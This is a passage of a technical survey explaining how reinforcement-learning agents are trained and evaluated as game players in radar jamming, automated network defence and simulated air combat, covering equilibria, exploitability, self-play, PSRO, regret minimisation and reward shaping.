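# Game-playing AI in radar jamming, network defence and air combat: how it is trained, tested and defeated

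## Three military contests as games between a learner and an opponent

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward it receives. DeepMind used this method to build programs that beat the best human players of Go and reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. Universities, defence agencies and aircraft makers now apply it to military and security problems that also involve an opponent. Three of these problems are a radar against a jammer, the defender of a computer network against an intruder, and one fighter aircraft against another.

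### The contests

A radar finds an aircraft by sending out short pulses of radio energy and detecting the echo. Each pulse is sent on a particular radio frequency, called its carrier frequency. A jammer, which may be on the aircraft itself, transmits noise to drown out the echo. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes two methods. Spot jamming concentrates the power on one frequency and works well when the radar's frequency is known. Barrage jamming spreads the power across a wide band, so the noise is weaker at each frequency. A frequency-agile radar makes spot jamming harder because it can change its carrier frequency from pulse to pulse. Some radars now change frequency within a single pulse because, according to *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a modern jammer can detect a carrier frequency within tens of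 nanoseconds, much less time than a pulse usually lasts.

An intruder typically enters a computer network through one exposed machine and moves from there to others until it reaches something worth stealing or breaking. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform for training automated defenders against this. The attackers on the platform can scan for open services, guess passwords and exploit known software flaws. The defender can block or redirect traffic, revoke certificates, start decoy services, or isolate a server and shut it down. Several of these defences also hurt legitimate users, so the defender cannot use all of them all the time. Human experts still do much of this work by hand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says automation aims to do some of their tasks at the speed of digital attacks.

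Air combat within visual range is a dogfight, in which each pilot manoeuvres to bring weapons to bear before the other can. Beyond visual range, pilots fight at longer distance with sensors and missiles. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), a learning program flies a simulated F-16. At every step it sets the throttle and three control surfaces, and chooses whether to fire a missile, fire the gun, release countermeasures or do nothing. A missile works only if the aircraft has a valid lock on its target and keeps it after firing. Similar programs have already flown real aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown an agent on a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range scenarios,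 according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*.

### Why rules written in advance fall behind

The older approach to all three contests uses rules that people write beforehand. For example, electronic warfare equipment on US aircraft identifies an enemy radar from its signal and applies the countermeasure that engineers have stored for it. DARPA argues in its summary of the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme that this method becomes less effective as radars become programmable and their behaviour becomes unknown.

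The stored files do change, but slowly. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reports that the US Air Force updated F-15s and B-52s every three months, and that the commander of the responsible wing wanted to cut that to three hours. It also describes an exercise in which a fighter unit met a simulated threat that was missing from its files and "lost" several aircraft. Specialists sent a new file in time for the next mission, but the unit did not know it had arrived, flew without it and lost aircraft again. A day later, with the file loaded, the unit avoided those losses.

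So the rule worked once it was updated. The difficulty was in noticing the change, writing a new rule and loading it into the aircraft. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that by 2025 the wing had halved its reprogramming time in some cases, and that reprogramming now needs to happen within days or even hours. Even that would be too slow against a radar that changes its behaviour during a single flight.

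The same weakness appears in the other two contests. One of Hammar's hand-written defences blocks traffic once the estimated probability of a break-in passes 0.75. An intruder who learns that threshold knows how much suspicious activity it can safely risk. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022) describes scripted air-combat opponents, which follow hand-written rules and do not learn. One such rule is to brake hard when an enemy closes in from behind, so that the enemy overshoots. This may well work the first time, but an opponent who has seen the manoeuvre can hang back and wait for it.

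### The common model

Game theory gives all three contests the same description. At any moment the contest is in some *state*: the positions, speeds and remaining weapons of two aircraft, say, or the list of machines an intruder controls. Each player receives an *observation*, which is whatever its sensors or logs reveal about the state, and chooses an *action*. The state then changes, partly by chance, in a way that depends on both actions. Hammar writes this for a network as

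$$s_{t+1} \sim f(s_t, a_t^{(D)}, a_t^{(A)})$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, the two $a$ terms are the actions of the defender and the attacker, and $f$ gives the probability of each possible next state.

A *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. It can name one definite action, or it can give probabilities from which the agent draws an action at random. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

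$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

People have to decide what to reward, and they can easily choose badly. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, give the example of a policy that locks every account on a network. This policy could score highly under a badly chosen reward, even though nobody could work on the network.

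The simplest version is a zero-sum game, in which the players have exactly opposed interests and their rewards always add up to zero. This suits radar jamming fairly well. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes a model by Bachmann and colleagues in which the radar maximises the probability of detecting a target while the jammer minimises it. A zero-sum game suits network defence less well, because a defender who shuts down a server loses the service without the intruder gaining a matching amount. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a game can also stop being zero-sum when designers use reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning.

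All three contests also have *partial observability*, meaning that a player sees only part of the true state. In the radar model of Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, both sides choose a frequency at the same moment and learn the other's choice only after the pulse. Liu and colleagues add that the radar can directly score only the frequencies it sent. A network defender may not know where the intruder is, or whether there is one. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) therefore has the defender plan against imaginary copies of the attacker, one starting from each possible point in the network.

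Some air combat research has avoided the problem of incomplete information. DeMay and colleagues concede that the simulated dogfights they organised had unrealistic features, including perfect information about the state. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives each aircraft its own limited observations.

When part of the state is hidden, the latest observation is rarely enough to act on. A suspicious login, for example, is stronger evidence of an attack if it follows an hour of scanning. The policy therefore needs either some memory of earlier observations or a belief, which is a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is.

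### Why a fixed environment is the wrong model

Most reinforcement learning is based on a simpler model with only one player, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a fixed transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the player's action.

An opponent fits into this model only by becoming part of the scenery. Suppose a jammer follows a fixed policy $\nu$ and picks action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$. Averaging over its choices gives the radar an ordinary transition function:

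$$T_\nu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

While $\nu$ is fixed, $T_\nu$ is fixed too, and the radar can learn it like any other fixed part of its environment. Once the jammer starts learning, both change, and the radar's earlier experience no longer describes the opponent it faces. This is worse for the radar than random drift, because the jammer moves towards whatever works against the radar's current behaviour.

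In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman proposed that machine learning use the Markov game, an older idea from game theory in which the transition function depends on every player's action and each player has its own reward. He tested the idea on a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Markov decision processes, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that optimises against a worst-case opponent. All four won more than 99% of their games against a player who moved at random.

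Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won none of their games. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%, below the 50% that perfect play would have won, because their training had not finished. Q-learning did so badly largely because it learns policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence.

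The mistake persists in applied work. Li and colleagues criticise earlier radar studies for treating the jammer as part of the environment, which ignores its ability to learn. McFadden and colleagues judged that 23 of the 66 papers they examined modelled the security task at least partly incorrectly, though an adapting attacker was only one of several possible causes.

The one-player model is still the right one against an attacker who follows a fixed script, and Hammar trains defenders against attackers who do and attackers who don't. The model also works against an opponent that reacts to recent moves by a stable rule, if the designer includes those moves in the state, but it fails when the rule keeps changing.

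### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A policy that is best against one jammer may be terrible against another, so "the best policy" needs a new definition if the opponent can change. A small example shows how game theorists deal with this.

A radar has two frequencies. A clean echo is worth 1.0 on frequency A and 0.6 on frequency B, perhaps because the target reflects B less strongly. Differences like this are realistic, since the simulated target used by Li and colleagues reflects 15 times as strongly on one frequency as on another. For each pulse, the radar and the jammer each choose one frequency at the same moment. If they choose the same one, the radar scores 0.

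Let the radar choose A with probability $p$. If the jammer covers A, the radar scores only when it uses B, for an average of $0.6(1-p)$. If the jammer covers B, the radar averages $p$. The jammer's *best response*, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent strategy, is whichever choice leaves the radar with less. The radar can therefore count on the smaller of the two averages and no more. Raising $p$ increases one and reduces the other, so the smaller one is as large as possible where they meet:

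$$0.6(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.6}{1.6} = 0.375$$

A radar that uses A with probability 0.375 averages 0.375 per pulse, whatever the jammer does. It uses A, its better frequency, less often than B because A is the frequency the jammer most needs to cover. If the jammer covers A with probability $q$, the radar averages $1-q$ by using A and $0.6q$ by using B. These are equal at $q = 0.625$, where the radar again averages 0.375.

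These two strategies form an *equilibrium*: neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Writing $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the radar's average score when the radar plays $\mu$ and the jammer plays $\nu$, and marking the equilibrium strategies with a star, the condition is

$$V^{\mu,\nu^*} \le V^{\mu^*,\nu^*} \le V^{\mu^*,\nu}$$

for every $\mu$ and $\nu$. The middle term is the *value* of the game, here 0.375. *R2PS* (2025) restates the classical results for two-player zero-sum Markov games: with finitely many states and actions at least one equilibrium exists, and all equilibria have the same value.

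If the radar chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the jammer's best response is to cover A all the time, which holds the radar to $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. A radar that always uses A gets 0, because the jammer stays on A. A radar that alternates strictly between A and B also gets 0 once the jammer has spotted the pattern, even though it uses each frequency half the time.

*Exploitability* puts a number on this weakness. It is how much worse a policy does against its best-responding opponent than an equilibrium policy would:

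$$\text{exploitability}(\mu) = V^{\mu^*,\nu^*} - \min_{\nu} V^{\mu,\nu}$$

The coin-tossing radar has an exploitability of 0.075, while the predictable ones have 0.375, the whole value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) average exploitability over both players in *Approximate Exploitability*, so published figures can describe a pair of policies rather than one player's policy.

| Radar's policy | Score against a coin-tossing jammer | Score against the equilibrium jammer | Score against a best response | Exploitability |
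| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| A or B by fair coin | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| A with probability 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

The most exploitable radar scores best against a jammer that tosses a coin, and all three radars score equally well against the equilibrium jammer, so a test against either opponent would not reveal that radar's weakness. The equilibrium radar policy scores lower against a naive jammer in return for a guaranteed score against a clever one. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the enemy is to adapt.

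Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium, because fixing one player's strategy reduces the game to a one-player problem. In the network game of *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025), the attacker's best response solves an ordinary Markov decision process, and the defender's solves a partially observable one. The defender's equilibrium policy in that game depends on whether its belief that the system is under attack passes a threshold. A threshold rule like the one Hammar tested can therefore be reasonable if the threshold is right for the game. In large games, researchers can only estimate exploitability, usually by training an opponent to play the best response.

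### How the contests differ in practice

Learning by trial and error takes at least thousands of attempts, and often far more, so nearly all of it happens in simulators. The *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy behaves in its training simulator and in the physical world, affects the three contests to different degrees.

For networks, Hammar built a virtual copy of the target system that runs the same software. An attack or a defensive change can take minutes in the copy but only milliseconds in the simulator, so Hammar trained the policies in the simulator and then moved them to the copy. They did slightly worse there but still clearly beat the hand-written rules. Hammar did not test them on a live network.

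Air combat leaves less time for each decision. Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that an AI-controlled F-16 manoeuvred near a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, or about 250 metres per second. Simulators can model flight in detail, but real sensor data is noisy and incomplete. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that experimental aircraft typically fly with simulated sensor inputs for that reason, and with a human safety pilot aboard.

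| Contest | Decision speed | What each side sees | Cost of an error | How faithfully it can be simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar and jammer | A new choice every pulse or part of a pulse | The other's signal, after both have chosen | A missed target; in war, possibly an aircraft | Signals well; an unfamiliar enemy's behaviour poorly |
| Network defender and intruder | Up to minutes for an action to take effect | Defender: alerts and logs. Intruder: what its scans and captured machines reveal | A stolen or broken system, or service cut off for legitimate users | Closely, with a virtual copy; human attackers less so |
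| Fighter and fighter | Continuous control, with fractions of a second mattering | The opponent by eye or sensor, with noise and gaps | An aircraft and possibly its crew | Flight well; sensors and enemy tactics less well |

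## How a policy is trained against opponents that also improve

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle an opponent whose policy stays fixed. Most methods for training against an improving opponent use the same algorithms but change which opponents the learner faces. Three algorithms recur in this work.

### The learning algorithms

A *deep Q-network* learns to predict how well each action will turn out. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ estimates $Q(s,a;\theta)$, the total discounted reward that a player can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then plays as well as it can. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate. To train the network, the algorithm takes one recorded step, in which the player received reward $r$ and arrived in a new state $s'$. The reward that actually arrived, plus the predicted value of the new state, makes a better-informed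 estimate than the original one. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap between the two:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two techniques that keep deep Q-network training stable. The algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, because successive steps are too similar. It also takes the prediction for the new state from a frozen copy of the network, with parameters $\theta^-$, which it updates only occasionally so that the training target doesn't move with every adjustment. A deep Q-network normally settles on one action per situation, and Littman's soccer players showed how badly such a policy can perform against an opponent who adapts.

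*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly. It plays a batch of games and estimates the *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ of each action, meaning how much better the action does than the policy's average from the same state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The danger is that a few lucky games change the policy drastically, so PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

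Here $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had probability 0.5 and worked well, raising its probability above 0.6 earns no further credit until the next batch.

*Soft actor-critic* (SAC) adds a reward for being unpredictable. It maximises

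$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. One network, the critic, estimates action values much as a deep Q-network does. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor can output continuous quantities such as a throttle setting, and the algorithm can reuse old data from a buffer, which PPO mostly throws away. Lockheed Martin used SAC for PHANG-MAN, its entrant in DARPA's simulated dogfights.

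None of these algorithms has a guarantee against an opponent that is also learning. Any such guarantee has to come from how the opponents are chosen or from changes to the algorithm.

### From one script to a pool of opponents

The simplest training opponent follows a script. Only the learner is updated, and with enough training it should approach a best response to that script. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a policy trained this way performs against other attackers.

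In the simulated game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server, and neither automatically learns when the other has taken it. At each of 100 steps, a player can do nothing, check who owns the resource, or seize it. Checking deducts 1 point, seizing deducts 2, and doing nothing deducts none. The owner earns 1 point per step. For a defender, seizing represents something like restoring a machine to a clean state. The opponents were five scripted attackers: one seizes the resource every fourth step, one seizes it in bursts, one becomes more likely to seize it the longer it has waited, and two check periodically and seize it if they have lost control.

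Cadet and colleagues used PPO to train a specialist defender against each of five scripted attackers. The specialists averaged 40.0 points against their own attackers but typically failed against others. A single defender trained on the five attackers one after another averaged 23.2. It nearly matched the specialist against the last attacker in the sequence (23.5 points to 23.7), but scored only 9.2 against the burst attacker, the second in the sequence, where the specialist scored 42.0. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the large jumps that a policy makes when it adapts to one opponent at a time.

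An opponent pool avoids those jumps by drawing a new opponent for each match. The designer chooses how often each opponent appears. Cadet and colleagues tried giving every attacker equal odds, and also tried giving more matches to attackers against which the defender held the resource for less than a target share of the time.

| How the defender trained | Average reward against the five training attackers | Average reward against seven altered attackers |
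| --- | --- | --- |
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Pool with equal odds | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Pool weighted by a 50% ownership target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Pool weighted by a 70% ownership target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The pool clearly helped, but the altered attackers were the same scripts with different timings. The defenders did best when the new interval was a multiple of the four-step interval they had trained on. This is some evidence that a pool protects against variations on known attacks. It is very little evidence about how the defenders would do against a new kind of attack, and a fixed pool doesn't guarantee protection against one.

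### Self-play, and how it goes round in circles

Scripted opponents never improve, so a learner eventually has nothing more to learn from them. In *naive self-play*, the current policy plays both sides, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. This method needs only the rules of the game and a reward.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a policy trained against itself can cycle through strategies without improving overall. In this example, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the policy currently plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against this policy, paper scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.1, so training makes the policy play paper more often. Once paper is common enough, scissors scores best, and after that rock does. Each version can beat the one before it, so the training record looks like steady progress despite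 the cycle.

At the equilibrium, the policy plays each of the three actions one third of the time and every action earns zero on average, so nothing pulls the policy back after a chance fluctuation pushes it away. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that a policy trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that lacks PPO's limit on step size, always drifted away, even when it started exactly at the equilibrium. A much larger entropy bonus slowed the drift but did not stop it.

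The same thing happens in bigger games. *GARIP* (2026) reports that in Leduc, a poker game with 288 distinguishable situations, naive self-play has an exploitability of 0.741, compared with 0.116 for a standard game-solving method.

Yet self-play can also work very well with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by plain policy-gradient self-play on an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Beating strong humans is a weaker test than surviving a best response, but the result makes it hard to dismiss self-play on the evidence of rock-paper-scissors alone.

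Cadet and colleagues saw a different failure when they added earlier versions of their defender to the pool. When checking carried little penalty, the policy soon found the obvious strategy of checking often and retaking the resource whenever it was lost. Two copies of this policy played to a stalemate, and performance against the scripted attackers fell.

### Learning against the past

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, breaks the circle by giving the learner a longer memory. In each round it computes a best response to the average of all earlier policies:

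$$\pi_t = \text{BR}\left(\text{avg}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1})\right)$$

A player plays the average by picking one of the stored policies at random before each game and using it throughout. In rock-paper-scissors the best responses still rotate, but each new one moves the average less, and the average approaches one third for each move. In a two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, the exploitability of the average falls to zero, although the latest policy alone may still be very easy to exploit.

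The neural version, *neural fictitious self-play*, replaces both calculations with networks. One network learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning. The other approximates the average by learning to imitate the player's past best responses. Each player uses a mixture of the two during training, and the imitation network is the final policy. Heinrich and Silver used a deep Q-network for the best response in 2016, while *BluffJAX* (2026) includes a version that uses PPO. The mathematical guarantee covers only exact best responses and exact averages, and the networks approximate both.

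*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) keeps the growing pool but chooses more carefully which opponents to train against. The algorithm plays every stored policy against every other and records the average results in a table. It treats the table as a small game and solves it for an equilibrium mixture of the stored policies. Then it trains a new policy as a best response to the mixture, adds that policy to the pool and repeats.

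Suppose the pool starts with a player who always chooses rock. The best response is paper. The equilibrium between these two is to play paper every time, so the next policy added is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against it. With exact best responses, the process always reaches such an equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game, but a large game may need an enormous number of policies first. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that every round of fictitious play or PSRO requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

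In practice the process stops early. *Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that froze each trained policy and then used PPO to train an opponent against it. These opponents beat the PSRO policy 97% of the time when it played on one side and 88% on the other. A policy trained with ordinary single-player PPO lost 99% of the time on both sides. PSRO made the policy slightly harder to beat, but it was still not close to an equilibrium.

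Cadet and colleagues call their method Flip-PSRO, but in their main experiments the pool never grows and the weights come from a scoring formula instead of an equilibrium. Their game is also not zero-sum, because each player loses reward for the actions it takes. The PSRO guarantee therefore does not apply to their defenders.

### Learning from regret

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) needs no best responses. It works on *information sets*, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as all the hands an opponent might hold. For each information set $I$ and action $a$, it adds up how much better the player would have done by always choosing $a$ there. It then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

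$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[v^t(I,a) - v^t(I)\right], \qquad \sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a), 0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R^T(I,a'), 0)}$$

The value $v$ is the expected payoff, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would lead to $I$ if the player tried to reach it. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Next time the player chooses in proportion to regret, playing paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. If both players keep doing this in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. As with fictitious play, their final strategies are not guaranteed to converge.

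The basic algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), goes through the whole game tree on every pass, which is impossible for a large game. Versions that sample individual games have to correct for how unlikely each sample was, and the corrections make the training data very noisy. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced the noise by training networks to learn cumulative advantages and using a value network as a baseline. Its versions of CFR learned faster than neural fictitious self-play in most of the eight test games. In a larger poker game, one of them won an average of 11.6 chips per match against five rule-based players, while an older neural form of CFR lost an average of 7.8.

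### Solving a small game at every step

Littman's minimax-Q instead builds the opponent's choice into the value estimate. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025) scales up a related idea for network defence. Its critic takes both sides' observations as input and outputs a table of values, one for each pair of Blue and Red actions. The algorithm solves the table for an equilibrium and trains each side's policy network to imitate its part of the solution. The critic learns from the average value under the current policies, because equilibrium values fluctuate too much early in training.

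The algorithm computes each equilibrium as if both sides' observations were known, but in the game it is meant to solve, the trained Blue agent sees only its own. The researchers have not proved that the algorithm converges in that case.

The test by Xie and colleagues is also inconclusive. They trained Blue and Red agents together for 1,000 epochs in CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated network, and evaluated the Blue agent against one fixed attacker called B-line. The Blue agent's average total reward levelled off at about −5,663, with a standard deviation of 4,350. An average of 107 attacks per episode succeeded. Xie and colleagues credit these attacks to the Blue agent, but by their own definition they are Red's actions. They conclude that their policies beat scripted ones, but they give no scores for another defender and no measure of exploitability.

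### Do the specialised methods earn their cost?

For about a decade, many researchers assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO were unsuitable for hidden-information games because self-play could cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had tuned them properly. Their argument starts from *magnetic mirror descent*, a policy-gradient method with the update

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi, m) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

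where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy $m$, often one that chooses evenly among all actions. The second keeps each step small. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards $m$ supplies the missing force back to the centre. PPO with a strong entropy bonus has roughly the same ingredients.

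The pull also shifts the equilibrium. In the earlier two-frequency example, it would move the radar from its safe 0.375 towards an even split, which a jammer can exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes two remedies: weakening the pull during training, or letting the reference policy slowly follow the learner. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can reach such a shifted equilibrium in this class of games.

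Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games, each with millions of distinguishable situations but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a form of liar's dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm on each game, then reran the best five with new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in all. PPO and two similar policy-gradient methods did best overall, though neural fictitious self-play sometimes matched them. PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and in only one game. The CFR-based method was uncompetitive in all five.

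The researchers acknowledge three limits to this result: four of the five games resemble each other, they tested the original PSRO but none of its dozens of later variants, and they stopped every run at 10 million steps, when the algorithms still seemed to be improving.

Some of the descendants do look better. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports much lower exploitability than vanilla or fictitious self-play in Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel. Xu and colleagues' method also beat two older policy-gradient methods, but they did not include PPO in the comparison. Rudolph and colleagues consider games as small as Leduc a poor guide, because success there means learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. Neither result directly addresses the claim about well-tuned PPO in larger games.

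Other recent work improves the policy-gradient method itself. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, traced some of PPO's noise to its advantage estimates. In a game where good players must randomise, the estimate for one action depends on the random actions that happen to follow it. Averaging over those later actions cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a Stratego program that won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the most decorated human player. They started training with a strong pull and large updates, then reduced both together, at a total cost of a few thousand dollars. The program also used search during play, so the match does not show how much the training method contributed.

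A more serious objection is that the earlier benchmarks require little exploration, as *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) points out. In a game from *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), players had to walk across a grid to select rock, paper or scissors, and forfeited if they failed to arrive. Most movement sequences in this game are useless, but pulling the policy towards choosing all moves equally often keeps favouring them. With one standard schedule for weakening that pull, PPO learned almost nothing for 7 million steps. It converged within 2 million when it was instead pulled towards a policy whose parameters were a slow average of its own past ones.

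On this evidence, a well-tuned PPO with a suitable pull is a sensible first choice and a baseline for any specialised method to beat. Whether this holds in the military contests is unknown. Rudolph and colleagues list radar jamming, intrusion response and aerial combat as fields that use the specialised methods, but ran no tests in those fields. Air combat looks more like the grid version than liar's dice, since most sequences of stick and throttle movements achieve nothing.

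### Helping the learner find the reward

A beginner in a dogfight simulator who earns points only for a kill may never earn any. With reward shaping, it could also earn points for getting behind the opponent. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this safely in a one-player problem. The designer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$ and pays the learner for the change:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

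A loop then earns no net benefit, and the best policy stays the same. Designers often add simpler bonuses that lack this property. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. A fighter that earns points for staying behind its opponent could likewise learn to follow it indefinitely without firing.

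In the network game PoolFlip, a defender who seizes the server at every step keeps control throughout, but loses 200 points to earn 100. If the designer rewarded only control, this policy would score very well, but in a real network it would mean repeatedly restoring the same machine while people tried to use it. Even the milder step of raising the ownership target from 50% to 70% lowered the defender's reward against both the familiar and the altered attackers, though its share of control rose from 76% to 81%.

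In a contest, adding a bonus to one side's reward can also make the game non-zero-sum, in which case the guarantees of fictitious play, PSRO and CFR no longer apply.

*Curriculum learning* starts with easier tasks, such as a slower opponent or a favourable position, without changing the reward. Lanier and colleagues start some training games partway through, from positions recorded from competent players, so the learner can practise the important decisions before it knows how to reach them. This lowered exploitability in their test games for the same amount of computing.

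When information is hidden, however, the learner also forms expectations from its starting positions. If most of a network defender's training games begin halfway through an intrusion, it will learn to read an ambiguous alert as an attack, because in training it usually was one. Lanier and colleagues showed that such a mismatch between training starts and normal starts can shift the equilibrium. To correct this, they mix in normal starts and give the policy a signal indicating which kind of game it is playing. After training, they set that signal to "normal".

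Neither aid is always necessary. Straka and colleagues based their agent's reward only on whether it won or lost, and the simulator they released can run more than 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, a learner can play enough games to find a rare reward by chance, which is much harder in a slow, detailed simulation of an aircraft or a network.

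## Radar against jammer

Radar jamming is the easiest of the three contests to model as a game. Each side chooses from a short list of frequencies, and a simulator can score the result with a few physics equations. Researchers have therefore tried many of the training methods described so far on it. Their studies differ greatly in how sophisticated the jammer's strategy can be, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing this.

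### Echoes, noise and false targets

A radar receiver always picks up some noise, so the radar needs a threshold for deciding that a signal contains an echo. A lower threshold catches more targets but produces more false alarms. At a given false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting a target depends on how strong the echo is compared with everything else that reaches the receiver. Liu and colleagues write this signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio as

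$$\text{SINR} = \frac{P_R}{P_0 + P_J\,\mathbb{1}(f_R = f_J)}$$

where $P_R$ is the power of the echo, $P_0$ the receiver's own noise and $P_J$ the power of the jamming. The last factor is 1 if the radar and the jammer use the same frequency and 0 otherwise, so jamming on the wrong frequency does nothing.

Cai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, turn this ratio into a detection probability with

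$$P_d = P_{fa}^{\,1/(1+\text{SINR})}$$

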